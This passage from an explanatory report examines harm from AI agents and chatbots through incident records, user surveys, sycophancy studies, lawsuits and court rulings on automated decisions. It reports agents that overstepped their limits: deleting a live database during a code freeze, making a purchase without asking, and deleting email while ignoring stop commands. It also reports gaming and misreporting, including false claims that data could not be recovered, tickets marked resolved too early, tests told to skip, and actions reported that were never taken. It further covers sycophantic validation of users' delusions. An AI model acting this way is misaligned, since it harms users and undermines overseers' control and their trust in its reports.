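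The damage can also reach people who never dealt with the agent. An agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore their place. In December 2025 Amazon assigned its coding agent Kiro to fix a bug, and the agent inherited the elevated access of an engineer who could change live systems without the required approval from two people. It deleted and rebuilt part of the system, and a cloud service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours.

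Some actions also destroy what people would need to reverse them. While clearing one project's temporary files, Google's Antigravity agent deleted everything on a section of the user's disk with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Attempts to recover the files mostly failed. People cannot always repair the harm from low-autonomy systems either. Microsoft's Copilot falsely accused a journalist, and the accusation came back three days after it was removed. The low-autonomy cases also include deaths linked to chatbots.

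Wang and colleagues say that the same model on the same task can fail differently depending on how a company sets it up. This is very likely true, but their incidents don't test it, because each one happened under a single setup. The experiments that gave a model the same request with and without tools are better evidence.

### Why the counts are not rates

The incident counts, 453 for low-autonomy systems and 242 for high-autonomy ones, don't show which kind is more dangerous, because nobody knows how often each kind was used. If the 453 came from a billion conversations and the 242 from a million delegated jobs, the high-autonomy systems failed more than 500 times as often per use. With some other totals, the low-autonomy systems would have the higher failure rate.

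News coverage distorts the counts further, since reporters are more likely to cover a deleted database than a loan officer who follows bad advice. Companies also catch many failures internally and never disclose them. The collection covers 2016 to 2026, with most of the high-autonomy cases near the end, so comparing the bands partly means comparing older systems with newer ones.

The percentages in the table have the same weakness, and Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from differences in their size. Even so, the difference in "no time to stop the action" is probably real, because it is large and fits the mechanism. The databases are little help in checking this, because neither records how autonomous the system was, how many steps it took after the last human input, or whether anyone could undo the result.

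### A deletion during a freeze

Individual cases can at least show how an instruction led to damage. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: it may go further than the user would approve because it is overeager, misjudge what an action will affect, follow instructions that an attacker has planted, or pursue a goal of its own. The company wrote that it did not currently see the last of these in practice. Overeagerness is a borderline case of misalignment, because the agent is trying to help but gives too little weight to what the user wants left alone.

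In July 2025 Jason Lemkin was using Replit's coding agent to build an app for members of SaaStr, the community he founded for people in the software business. On the ninth day he had a freeze in place, which meant the agent was not to change anything. According to SaaStr, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent ran some database queries that came back empty, then ran commands that deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

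When Lemkin asked whether he could get the data back, the agent falsely replied that he couldn't. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered it manually. Within days, Replit announced that it would separate test and live databases, make restoring data easier and add a planning-only mode for the agent.

The deletion, which got most of the attention, turned out to be reversible, but the agent's bad advice nearly made it permanent. If Lemkin had believed the agent and started again, he would have lost the data through advice that could have an effect only if he acted on it. He later told Fortune that, knowing what he knew by then, he would have challenged the agent's account.

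The agent later said it had panicked, and SaaStr accused it of lying and trying to conceal what it had done. Neither is good evidence of a hidden goal. A language model asked to explain its behaviour produces a plausible explanation, which may have little to do with the actual cause. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent made the false statement about recovery because it "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", TechTarget reported. The public record can't rule out that the agent was trying to hide what it had done, but missing documentation is enough to explain the statement.

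The design of the system explains much of the rest. SaaStr had not realised that its test and live versions shared a database, so an agent working on the test version could destroy live data. The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and according to SaaStr, Replit had no means of enforcing it. The agent was still at fault for repeatedly ignoring a clear instruction, but under the access rules Replit introduced afterwards, the same fault would have destroyed only test data.

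### A question about the price of eggs

Geoffrey Fowler wrote in his *Washington Post* column about a smaller problem he had in 2025. He asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". The agent needed his logins for grocery delivery services to compare prices, and he didn't think at the time about the credit cards saved in those accounts.

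Operator first found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price. Operator then switched to another service, Instacart, sent no messages for a while, and bought a dozen eggs. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* gives the total as $31.43.

Fowler asked Operator for the cheapest eggs, and it spent $31 on them. If it had only reported that option, Fowler would have closed the window, and almost all of the harm would have been avoided, because anyone can see that $31 is too much for eggs. In the experiments on wrong advice, people often went along with the AI, so limiting it to advice removed only part of the harm.

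As a safeguard, OpenAI's Operator was supposed to ask before buying anything. OpenAI told The Washington Post that the agent had made a mistake and that it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". The company promised stricter confirmation for purchases. Fowler received the eggs, so his loss was the difference between what he paid and what they were worth to him.

A single purchase can't show whether Operator had a misaligned objective. It may have misread the request, perhaps by treating permission to add eggs as permission to order them. Or its training may have rewarded completed orders so heavily that it tended to buy whenever it could. Distinguishing these explanations would require logs of many price searches, which OpenAI had but Fowler did not.

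The access problem is easier to identify. Someone who only wants prices has no reason to give an agent a credit card, but the delivery services offered no login that allowed searching without buying. The agent was therefore able to spend money before it had made any mistake.

### An inbox and a lost instruction

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw almost the same job as Emily's in the AuthorizationBench tests. She asked it to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent had worked well on a small practice inbox.

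Yue's real inbox was much bigger. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the agent's software replaces the earlier part with a summary, a step called *compaction*. Yue explained, in a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, that compaction had dropped her original instruction. The agent then began deleting emails from her inbox.

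A screenshot on Willison's blog shows that Yue asked the agent at 6:00 PM to describe what it was doing, then told it to stop three times over the next three minutes, the last time in capitals. It carried on, and one of the notes in its commands was to keep looping "until we clear everything old". She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to get to her computer to shut it down. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), she described telling the agent to confirm before acting and then watching it rapidly delete her inbox.

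Wang and colleagues write that the agent permanently deleted more than 200 emails, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that it tried to delete them.

If Yue's diagnosis is right, the cause was a software failure with nothing hidden about it. For a few minutes the agent pursued a goal she didn't share, clearing out old mail, because a sentence was missing. Putting the sentence back would presumably have removed that goal, without the retraining that the loan model would need. Yue wasn't certain that this was the full explanation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that when someone suggested the agent might have had standing instructions to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all of those she could find but might have missed something.

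The lost instruction doesn't explain why the agent ignored the later ones. Yue's messages telling it to stop came after the compaction, so they should have been among the most recent in the conversation. The software may not have passed them to the model until a batch of commands had finished, which would be a flaw in the design of the stop control. Or the model may have read them and continued, which would be a much more worrying flaw in the model itself. It isn't clear from the published accounts which happened.

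In either case, only one sentence had kept the agent from deleting mail. With read-only access, the worst it could have done would have been to produce a bad list. The successful trial also gave false reassurance, because the practice inbox was too small to trigger the step that failed.

### What users complain about

Yue, Fowler and Lemkin would all have refused if their agents had asked first, which is partly why their cases became public. When an agent oversteps in a way its user would have approved, the user doesn't post an angry complaint and nobody files an incident record, even if the action was a mistake.

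For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI agents and language models, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a language model to find accounts of agents handling a delegated task in a way the user hadn't expected. They found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 categories.

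| Complaint | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ran on without making progress | 1,017 | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0% |
| Reported actions it had not taken | 679 | 10.3% |
| Did work outside the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential action without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Met the measure but missed the purpose | 127 | 1.9% |
| Asked when it should have carried on | 81 | 1.2% |
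| Left the role it had been given | 52 | 0.8% |

The last row includes agents that leave an advisory role. In one example, a user wanted recommendations on a piece of writing, and the agent started rewriting sections of it. The problem appears rare, at 0.8%, but that figure could be too high or too low. It may be too high because the category covers any assigned role, so some of the 52 may have nothing to do with advice. It may be too low because a complaint like Yue's could just as easily be classified as ignoring an instruction or acting without asking, which are much larger categories, and because the model missed about a third of the failures that human readers identified.

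The row closest to a misaligned objective covers agents that meet the measure but miss the purpose, which Mittal and colleagues call deceptive optimisation. One user assessed a customer-support agent by how quickly it resolved requests, and the agent learned to mark them as resolved before customers confirmed that their problems were fixed. This is the same mistake as the bank's, with speed as the proxy instead of punctual payment. Unlike the deletions and the eggs, the false marking would have continued every day until someone compared the records with what customers were saying. Another user asked an agent to make failing software tests pass, and the agent told the system to skip them.

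Like the incident counts, these numbers don't measure how common each failure is. To check, Mittal and colleagues described the failures to 73 experienced users and asked which ones they had experienced. The ranking on Reddit had essentially no correlation with the ranking in the survey. Excessive praise and apology made up 1.3% of the complaints, but 13 of the 16 people asked about it had experienced it. People seem to post about what annoys or alarms them and put up with the rest. Four of 17 had seen an agent satisfy a measure without achieving its purpose, though groups this small give only a rough idea of how common a failure is.

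People in the survey also thought that the most serious failures, such as an agent bypassing a security control or acting without asking, would be the hardest to notice. Many of these ratings came from people who had never experienced the failure and may have assumed that anything so serious must be well hidden. But if they are even roughly right, complaints and incident records will tend to leave out some of the worst cases. A support request closed too early is harder to notice than an empty inbox because it looks just like one the agent resolved.

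When asked what they would change after a failure, people most often proposed better instructions, which made up 36% of the longer-term remedies among those who had experienced the failure themselves. Those who had only imagined it were more likely to propose restricting what the agent could do. Mittal and colleagues describe the users who had experienced a failure as more pragmatic, and instructions are quicker to change than permissions. But Lemkin had already given his agent eleven warnings in capital letters, and more warnings would not have separated the databases.

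## Records of harm from chatbots that only talk

Removing an agent's permissions protects databases and inboxes, but a chatbot with no permissions can still do serious harm because people act on what it writes. Low-autonomy systems, which include chatbots, account for nearly two thirds of the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected.

### How agreement turns into action

The best-documented fault in such chatbots is *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with users or flatter them even when that makes answers less accurate. It starts with training that rewards approval, since people tend to like answers that agree with them. This training uses approval as a proxy for helpfulness, which works poorly when the helpful answer is unwelcome.

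Suppose a man notices two large withdrawals from his elderly mother's account and suspects his sister. He asks a chatbot, which replies that he is right to be worried. The next evening he adds that his sister has a new car. The conversation now includes the chatbot's earlier agreement as well as the new detail, and the chatbot agrees more firmly. After two weeks of this, he reports his sister to the police, although the withdrawals had paid for a new boiler.

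The man was the only person who reviewed the advice, and he asked for it because he already half believed the accusation. The professionals who followed wrong advice in experiments could usually check it against a picture or a gauge, but he checked it against his own suspicion, which the chatbot's answer was based on.

Controlled experiments support part of this account. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues reported two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Sycophantic answers left people more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. People also rated those answers as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again. The experiments measured people's intentions but not their later behavior.

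### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI rolled out a new version of its GPT-4o model to ChatGPT users on April 24 and 25, 2025. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admits that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI explained that when it trains a model, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover things like whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not determine how much of the problem came from the buttons.

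Before the launch, OpenAI let a small number of users try the new version, and they seemed to like it. But this test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was poorly suited to show that training on those ratings had gone wrong. The hospital that predicted patients' costs would have had the same problem if it had checked its software against costs. OpenAI's safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, and none of the tests that could stop a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

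By Sunday, April 27, the company knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day. The fault lasted around five days, compared with two months for the bank's advisory model.

Those five days still matter because so many people use ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts the number at 500 million a week at the time. If 300 million of them used the new version, and it pushed one in 100,000 into a serious decision they would not have made otherwise, it affected 3,000 people. Restoring the old model could not undo what people had already done. Nobody knows the real number, and OpenAI did not report that anyone was harmed.

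Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed "a model that so clearly has different goals than they want for it". That fairly describes a misaligned objective, since OpenAI's written rules for its models discourage sycophancy. The model had learned to please people, partly from its users' feedback, and had no hidden plan.

### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

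Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied how often ordinary conversations go wrong, which a company's account of one bad week can't show. They looked for harmful patterns in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

To protect privacy, language models read the conversations instead of people. A small model discarded conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe" on three risks: that the conversation could distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgments with the AI's, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions. The researchers call these risks "disempowerment potential" because they could rarely tell from a transcript what the person did next. The larger model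 also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user who came back to say they regretted sending a message Claude had written.

| What the model found | Share of conversations | Number per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Signs that the user adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs that the user took an action against their own values | 0.018% | 18,000 |
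| User in a severely vulnerable state | about 0.3% | about 300,000 |

The last column matters because Sharma and colleagues think 100 million conversations a day is a conservative figure for a popular chatbot. The column's figures apply to other chatbots only if they behave like Claude and attract similar users, which they may not.

The rate also varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of all use. A chatbot used mostly for personal advice could have a much higher overall rate.

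In the conversations that distorted beliefs, Claude often confirmed what the user already thought and rarely invented things. In one group of severe cases, users believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, using words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Users seldom tested the claims, and most of these conversations escalated. Some people ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators, and most of those who acted on such beliefs still held them at the end of the conversation.

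Small errors by the grading model could change the rates a lot. If it wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as a severe distortion of belief, those mistakes would make up about two thirds of the 0.076%. More than 95% of its grades in a check fell within one level of the human rating, but on a four-level scale that includes moderate cases graded as severe. Other errors push the rates down. The first model discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept, and many people who regret following a chatbot's advice never return to tell it so. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

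### Good ratings for bad advice

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user had adopted a distorted belief. The share was below average only in conversations with signs that users had acted, or judged something, against their own values. Those signs often included regret.

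A company that judged conversations by user ratings would therefore count some of the worst ones as successes. The comparison doesn't show that the risky answers caused the good ratings, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less agreeable reply. But the pattern fits OpenAI's experience with the thumbs-up button.

Many developers train a separate *preference model* to predict which answers people should prefer, rather than using raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited harmful agreement, had Claude answer each one up to 32 times, and used the preference model to pick the best answer. The selected answers were about as likely to be harmful as answers chosen at random.

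Among rated conversations, risky ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Claude may have changed, or people may have grown more willing to tell it about their troubles. As models make fewer simple mistakes, people may also submit fewer ratings about them, so personal conversations would make up a larger share of the sample.

Vulnerable people appeared more often in the risky conversations and more often showed signs of actual harm. The loan formula doesn't account for this because it multiplies the average rate of bad advice by the average rate at which people follow it. Suppose that 10,000 of a million conversations involve someone in crisis. The chatbot gives bad advice in 5% of those and 0.1% of the rest, and people in crisis follow 60% of it while others follow 10%. Then 399 people act on bad advice, but multiplying the averages predicts only about 156. A chatbot can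 therefore do a lot of harm even if most people ignore its advice, if its worst advice goes to those least able to reject it.

### What the lawsuits allege

The most serious claims about chatbots come from court filings, which set out one side's case. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. The eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

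The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it and use it more. They say ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to hurt themselves or others. Their main legal claim is that OpenAI told the public ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They could probably win on that claim without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. The complaints also cover agents that broke into other companies' systems, so they are not only about talk. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want changes to ChatGPT as well as penalties and damages.

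OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take a break, and that no system can be perfect. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all of the states' examples may predate that version. The states doubt that the current version is any safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections didn't work as intended.

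Florida filed the first state suit in June, and California followed in November, calling OpenAI a "public nuisance", as KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports. Families and former users have brought many more suits, including 33 coordinated cases in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). At the start of December, the San Francisco cases had not yet settled whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

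In one of those cases, Charbel Habib alleges that dark philosophical discussions with ChatGPT led his 15-year-old son, Mathias, to take his own life. He told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that the chatbot had persuaded his son that someone with his character was bound to suffer. By his count, the words "eudaimonia" (the ancient Greek idea of a good life) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. If his account is right, these were repeated conversations of the kind Sharma and colleagues describe, with no adult present.

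Some of the medical cases involve a different danger, that a chatbot's advice leads someone to reduce or delay treatment. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A patient can stop taking such a drug without anyone's permission, although starting it requires a prescription. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Delaying care involved no action that anyone else could notice.

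Even if these allegations are true, not all of them describe misalignment. A bad medication schedule may be an ordinary mistake caused by a lack of medical knowledge. But if a chatbot agrees with a frightened patient because patients like agreement, more medical knowledge would not fix the problem.

A chatbot's advice can also hurt people who never received it and so had no chance to reject it. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that the company could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone in a way that could have prevented the attack.

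### Whether the chatbot was the cause

People in crisis often turn to chatbots, so many of those who die by suicide will have talked to one beforehand, even if it had no influence on them. The World Health Organization puts the world's suicide rate at about nine per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 45,000 of a chatbot's 500 million users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Changing the rate by 1% would cause or prevent about 450 deaths a year. Lawsuits can't show whether a chatbot causes more deaths than it prevents, because families have no reason to sue when someone decides to live.

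In a single case, a transcript can show that a chatbot encouraged someone, but not what that person would have done without the chatbot. Even so, that is more than investigators usually learn about the last conversations of a person who has died. The person chose the questions and carried out the final act, so from outside it looks like their own decision. The man who reported his sister would probably tell the police that he had worked it out himself.

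Companies could learn more about these harms than they have. When OpenAI tests a new version on some of its users, it can compare them with users who kept the old one. It could follow both groups for months and ask about their decisions and health. A small test would include too few deaths to compare, but it might detect an increase in quarrels, missed medical appointments or dropped medication. It would need to run much longer than a test of whether people like the new version.

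### What talk alone cannot do

In February 2023 a journalist spent two hours trying to get Microsoft's Bing chatbot to return to ordinary searching while it declared its love for him and insisted that he didn't love his wife. As Wang and colleagues point out, he could close the window. Lemkin could not stop Replit's agent that way, because he learned of the deletion only after it had happened.

A chatbot with no tools can't delete a database in nine seconds or take a cloud service offline. A person has to carry out each harm, which usually takes time, and meanwhile they may reconsider or mention the plan to a friend. This delay protects people much better against a sudden bad idea than against one that a chatbot has agreed with every evening for two weeks. It offers the least protection to people who have nobody else to talk to. In about a quarter of the Claude conversations that showed moderate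 or severe dependence on the AI, the user's other sources of support had collapsed.

The delay is also a poor guide to how bad the harm is or whether anyone can reverse it. Lemkin got his data back, but the families in San Francisco are suing over deaths.

The chatbots in these cases are also gaining tools. In October 2026 OpenAI began rolling out Dots, a system of autonomous agents inside ChatGPT. A sycophantic chatbot that could send messages might report the man's sister on the first evening, before he had convinced himself to report her.

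## Court rulings and official inquiries on who really decided

A company that supplies harmful advice can argue that someone else made the decision. Judges and government reviewers have checked that defence against evidence of who decided, including banks' lending habits, the timing of rejection emails and tens of thousands of benefit files.

### When a credit score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In practice, this bans such decisions unless a contract makes them necessary, EU or national law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, there must be safeguards, including a way to bring in a human and contest the result.

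The June loan model clearly falls under the ban. The January model seems not to, because an officer decides on each case. A company might therefore hope to avoid the ban by putting an employee between the computer and the customer, even one who does very little.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, made it harder for a company to argue that it only advises in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans and sends the scores to lenders. A lender refused a woman, known as OQ, a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her, it told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

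The court considered three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person significantly. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, which SCHUFA did automatically. The German judges who referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", and the court relied on this finding to assess the effect on the person. It concluded that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

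The bank employee hardly matters in this reasoning, because the court asked whether the scoring was automated, not whether the lending was. The court also argued that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not get an explanation from anybody. The bank generally would not know the reasons, and SCHUFA, which knew them, would not count as having decided.

The court's test resembles the follow rate, but "almost all cases" also includes the many low scores that were presumably right. A bank that follows highly accurate scores would meet the test as easily as one whose staff have stopped checking them. The test makes sense as a rule about who decided, but it is a poor measure of how much harm the human reviewer prevents.

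The ruling also leaves questions open. The court set no percentage, and Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result depends on a factual finding about how lenders behaved. A lender whose officers regularly approved people with low scores might get a different ruling. The January bank, which runs its own model and could explain a refusal itself, might too. The court did not ban credit scoring. According to the National Law Review, the court left the German judges to decide whether German law contains a valid exception.

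In February 2025 the same court ruled on the kind of explanation OQ had wanted. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that people are entitled to an understandable account of how the system used their data, and that a formula alone is not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. The wedding photographer could use this right to learn that late payments in winter had lowered the score, and then explain the seasonal income to somebody.

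In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 so that a company could automate a decision needed for a contract even where a human could have made it. The change would make automatic refusals easier to defend, but it would not reverse the SCHUFA ruling, which concerns what counts as an automated decision.

### Hiring software as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, which makes software that employers use to collect and screen applications. He says every application failed. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. US discrimination law covers employers, their agents and employment agencies, so he had to argue that Workday was one of these.

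In January 2024 the court rejected his first attempt because he had not alleged enough to show that Workday was an employment agency, but it let him try again (Law and the Workplace, 2024). He then argued that Workday was the employers' agent.

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin accepted that argument as plausible in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* She reasoned that employers had allegedly handed Workday a traditional part of their job, rejecting candidates or moving them forward. Mobley applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m., which suggested that no person had been involved. By contrast, Lin reasoned, if an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birthdate and drop everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the employer chose the rule.

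Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical case in which a vendor's tool secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges and employers use it without knowing this. The lawyer agreed that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about the screening. Lin concluded that apparently nobody would be liable unless the vendor could be liable as an agent. The tool in this example has a misaligned objective hidden from its users, and the defence that the employer made the decision would be weakest in such a case.

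Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had offered no facts suggesting that Workday meant to discriminate, and also dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency. The surviving claims concern *disparate impact*, meaning that a practice puts one group at a disadvantage whatever its purpose.

In May 2025, in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Judge Lin provisionally allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of a nationwide group. The group covers people aged 40 and over who have applied for jobs through Workday since September 2020 and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. Workday objected that its software does not recommend anyone, cannot reject anyone without some involvement by the employer, and has features that employers can ignore or switch off. Lin replied that taking part in a decision is "broader than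 auto-rejections". One Workday tool grades how well an applicant's skills match a job, from "strong" to "low", and a "low" grade could count as a refusal to recommend.

In the SCHUFA case, much depended on how heavily banks relied on the score. Lin thought the group could proceed however much weight each employer gave Workday's output, because all its members had allegedly competed at a disadvantage. News reports on the Workday case often mention 1.1 billion applications. That is Workday's count of applications rejected in the period, not the number of people or the size of the group.

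Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age law gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim, a view that two federal appeals courts share, according to HR Dive. The case continued anyway after a March order that Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, sums up as "not much, carry on." In July Lin refused Workday an immediate appeal. The two sides were still gathering evidence, according to Mealey's (2026) in *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*.

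So far, the court has decided that Mobley may pursue these claims. It has not found that the software discriminated, that it rejected anyone by itself, or that Workday was the employers' agent. For the 2024 order, the judge had to assume that the facts alleged in the complaint were true.

Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, writes as though automatic rejection were established, but makes a useful proposal for the harder case where recruiters review the output. If recruiters can override the software but almost never do, Chang would treat the vendor as if its software had rejected applicants directly. Applicants can't see override rates before they sue, so Chang suggests citing public evidence, such as a vendor's advertising that its product cuts screening time. A low override rate can also mean that the software is good, but a vendor whose software effectively makes the decision should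 probably be held responsible for it either way.

In 2025, California finalised rules that define an employer's agent to include anyone who carries out a traditional function of the employer, even if an automated system does part of the work.

### Michigan's fraud findings, with and without staff

Michigan used its MiDAS system to look for fraud by people claiming unemployment benefit, and from October 2013 to August 2015 the system could handle a case from suspicion to punishment. Unlike in the court cases, errors were counted separately for decisions made by the computer alone and for decisions in which staff took part.

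The system compared claims with employers' wage records, which often gave only quarterly totals, so it spread each total evenly over the weeks. If someone earned $6,500 in five weeks, lost the job and claimed benefits for the remaining eight weeks of the quarter, the system would show earnings of $500 in each of the thirteen weeks. An honest claimant would then appear to have been working while on benefits.

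MiDAS then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire with a ten-day deadline. Certain answers, or a failure to reply, led to a finding of fraud. MiDAS could then seize tax refunds and part of a person's wages. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2020), called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" because it followed fixed logic trees. It used mismatches between records as a proxy for fraud, although innocent mistakes also produce mismatches.

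The state later reviewed the fraud penalties that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Who made the finding | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The 85% figure is better because it comes from the completed review.

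The state didn't assign cases to the two groups at random, so the figures don't show that involving staff halved the error rate. Investigators may have received cases with stronger evidence of fraud. They also had contact with claimants, so the 44% partly reflects better information as well as human judgment. How the cases were divided also seems uncertain, because in May 2017 the agency put the groups at just over 20,000 and about 28,000 cases, very different from the totals it gave in August.

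On the other hand, the comparison could understate how much staff helped, because the review covered only cases that ended in a fraud penalty. The table leaves out flagged claims that investigators checked and cleared.

A reversal also didn't always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. In most reversed cases, the state had overpaid someone who had not intended to cheat. Wrongly finding fraud in those cases was still a serious error, but it differs from accusing someone who had been paid correctly.

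By May 2017 reviewers had gone through 14,454 cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of those reversals, staff had let through the same faulty rule that the computer used, which averaged wages over a quarter. Without those reversals, the reversal rate would have been about 13% instead of 47.5%.

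Michigan stopped making fully automatic findings in August 2015. A lawyer for the claimants told the Metro Times that people were now applying many of the same abusive standards. He was arguing for his clients, but the wage-averaging figures make the complaint believable.

Working out who was responsible took much longer. Ferguson (2023) reported in *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error* that a divided federal appeals court sharply criticised the system that year but held that the agency's leaders need not face a jury. The University of Michigan (2024) describes a $20 million settlement that claimants had waited nearly nine years for.

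### One adviser for many landlords

RealPage sells software that recommends rents, often to landlords who compete with each other. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued the company. They alleged that landlords gave it private data about their rents and vacancies, and that the software used the data to advise their competitors.

Landlords could reject RealPage's rent recommendations. ProPublica reported in 2022, citing former RealPage employees, that landlords adopted as many as 90% of them. RealPage says that acceptance rates vary widely and are far lower than critics allege, and that it never punishes anyone for declining. The Justice Department alleged that the company made it easier to accept a recommendation than to refuse it. For instance, landlords could turn on automatic acceptance, while a property manager who wanted to depart from a recommendation might have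 to justify it to a pricing adviser. When a landlord used automatic acceptance, the system was acting rather than advising, even though RealPage sold recommendations.

Shared advice can do harm even when every landlord reviews it properly. Suppose ten landlords in a town each own 102 flats and let 100 of them at $1,500 a month. If only one landlord raises the rent to $1,600, ten of that landlord's tenants move to the others, and the landlord collects $144,000 a month instead of $150,000. If all ten raise it together, tenants have nowhere cheaper to go, so each landlord loses only two tenants and collects $156,800.

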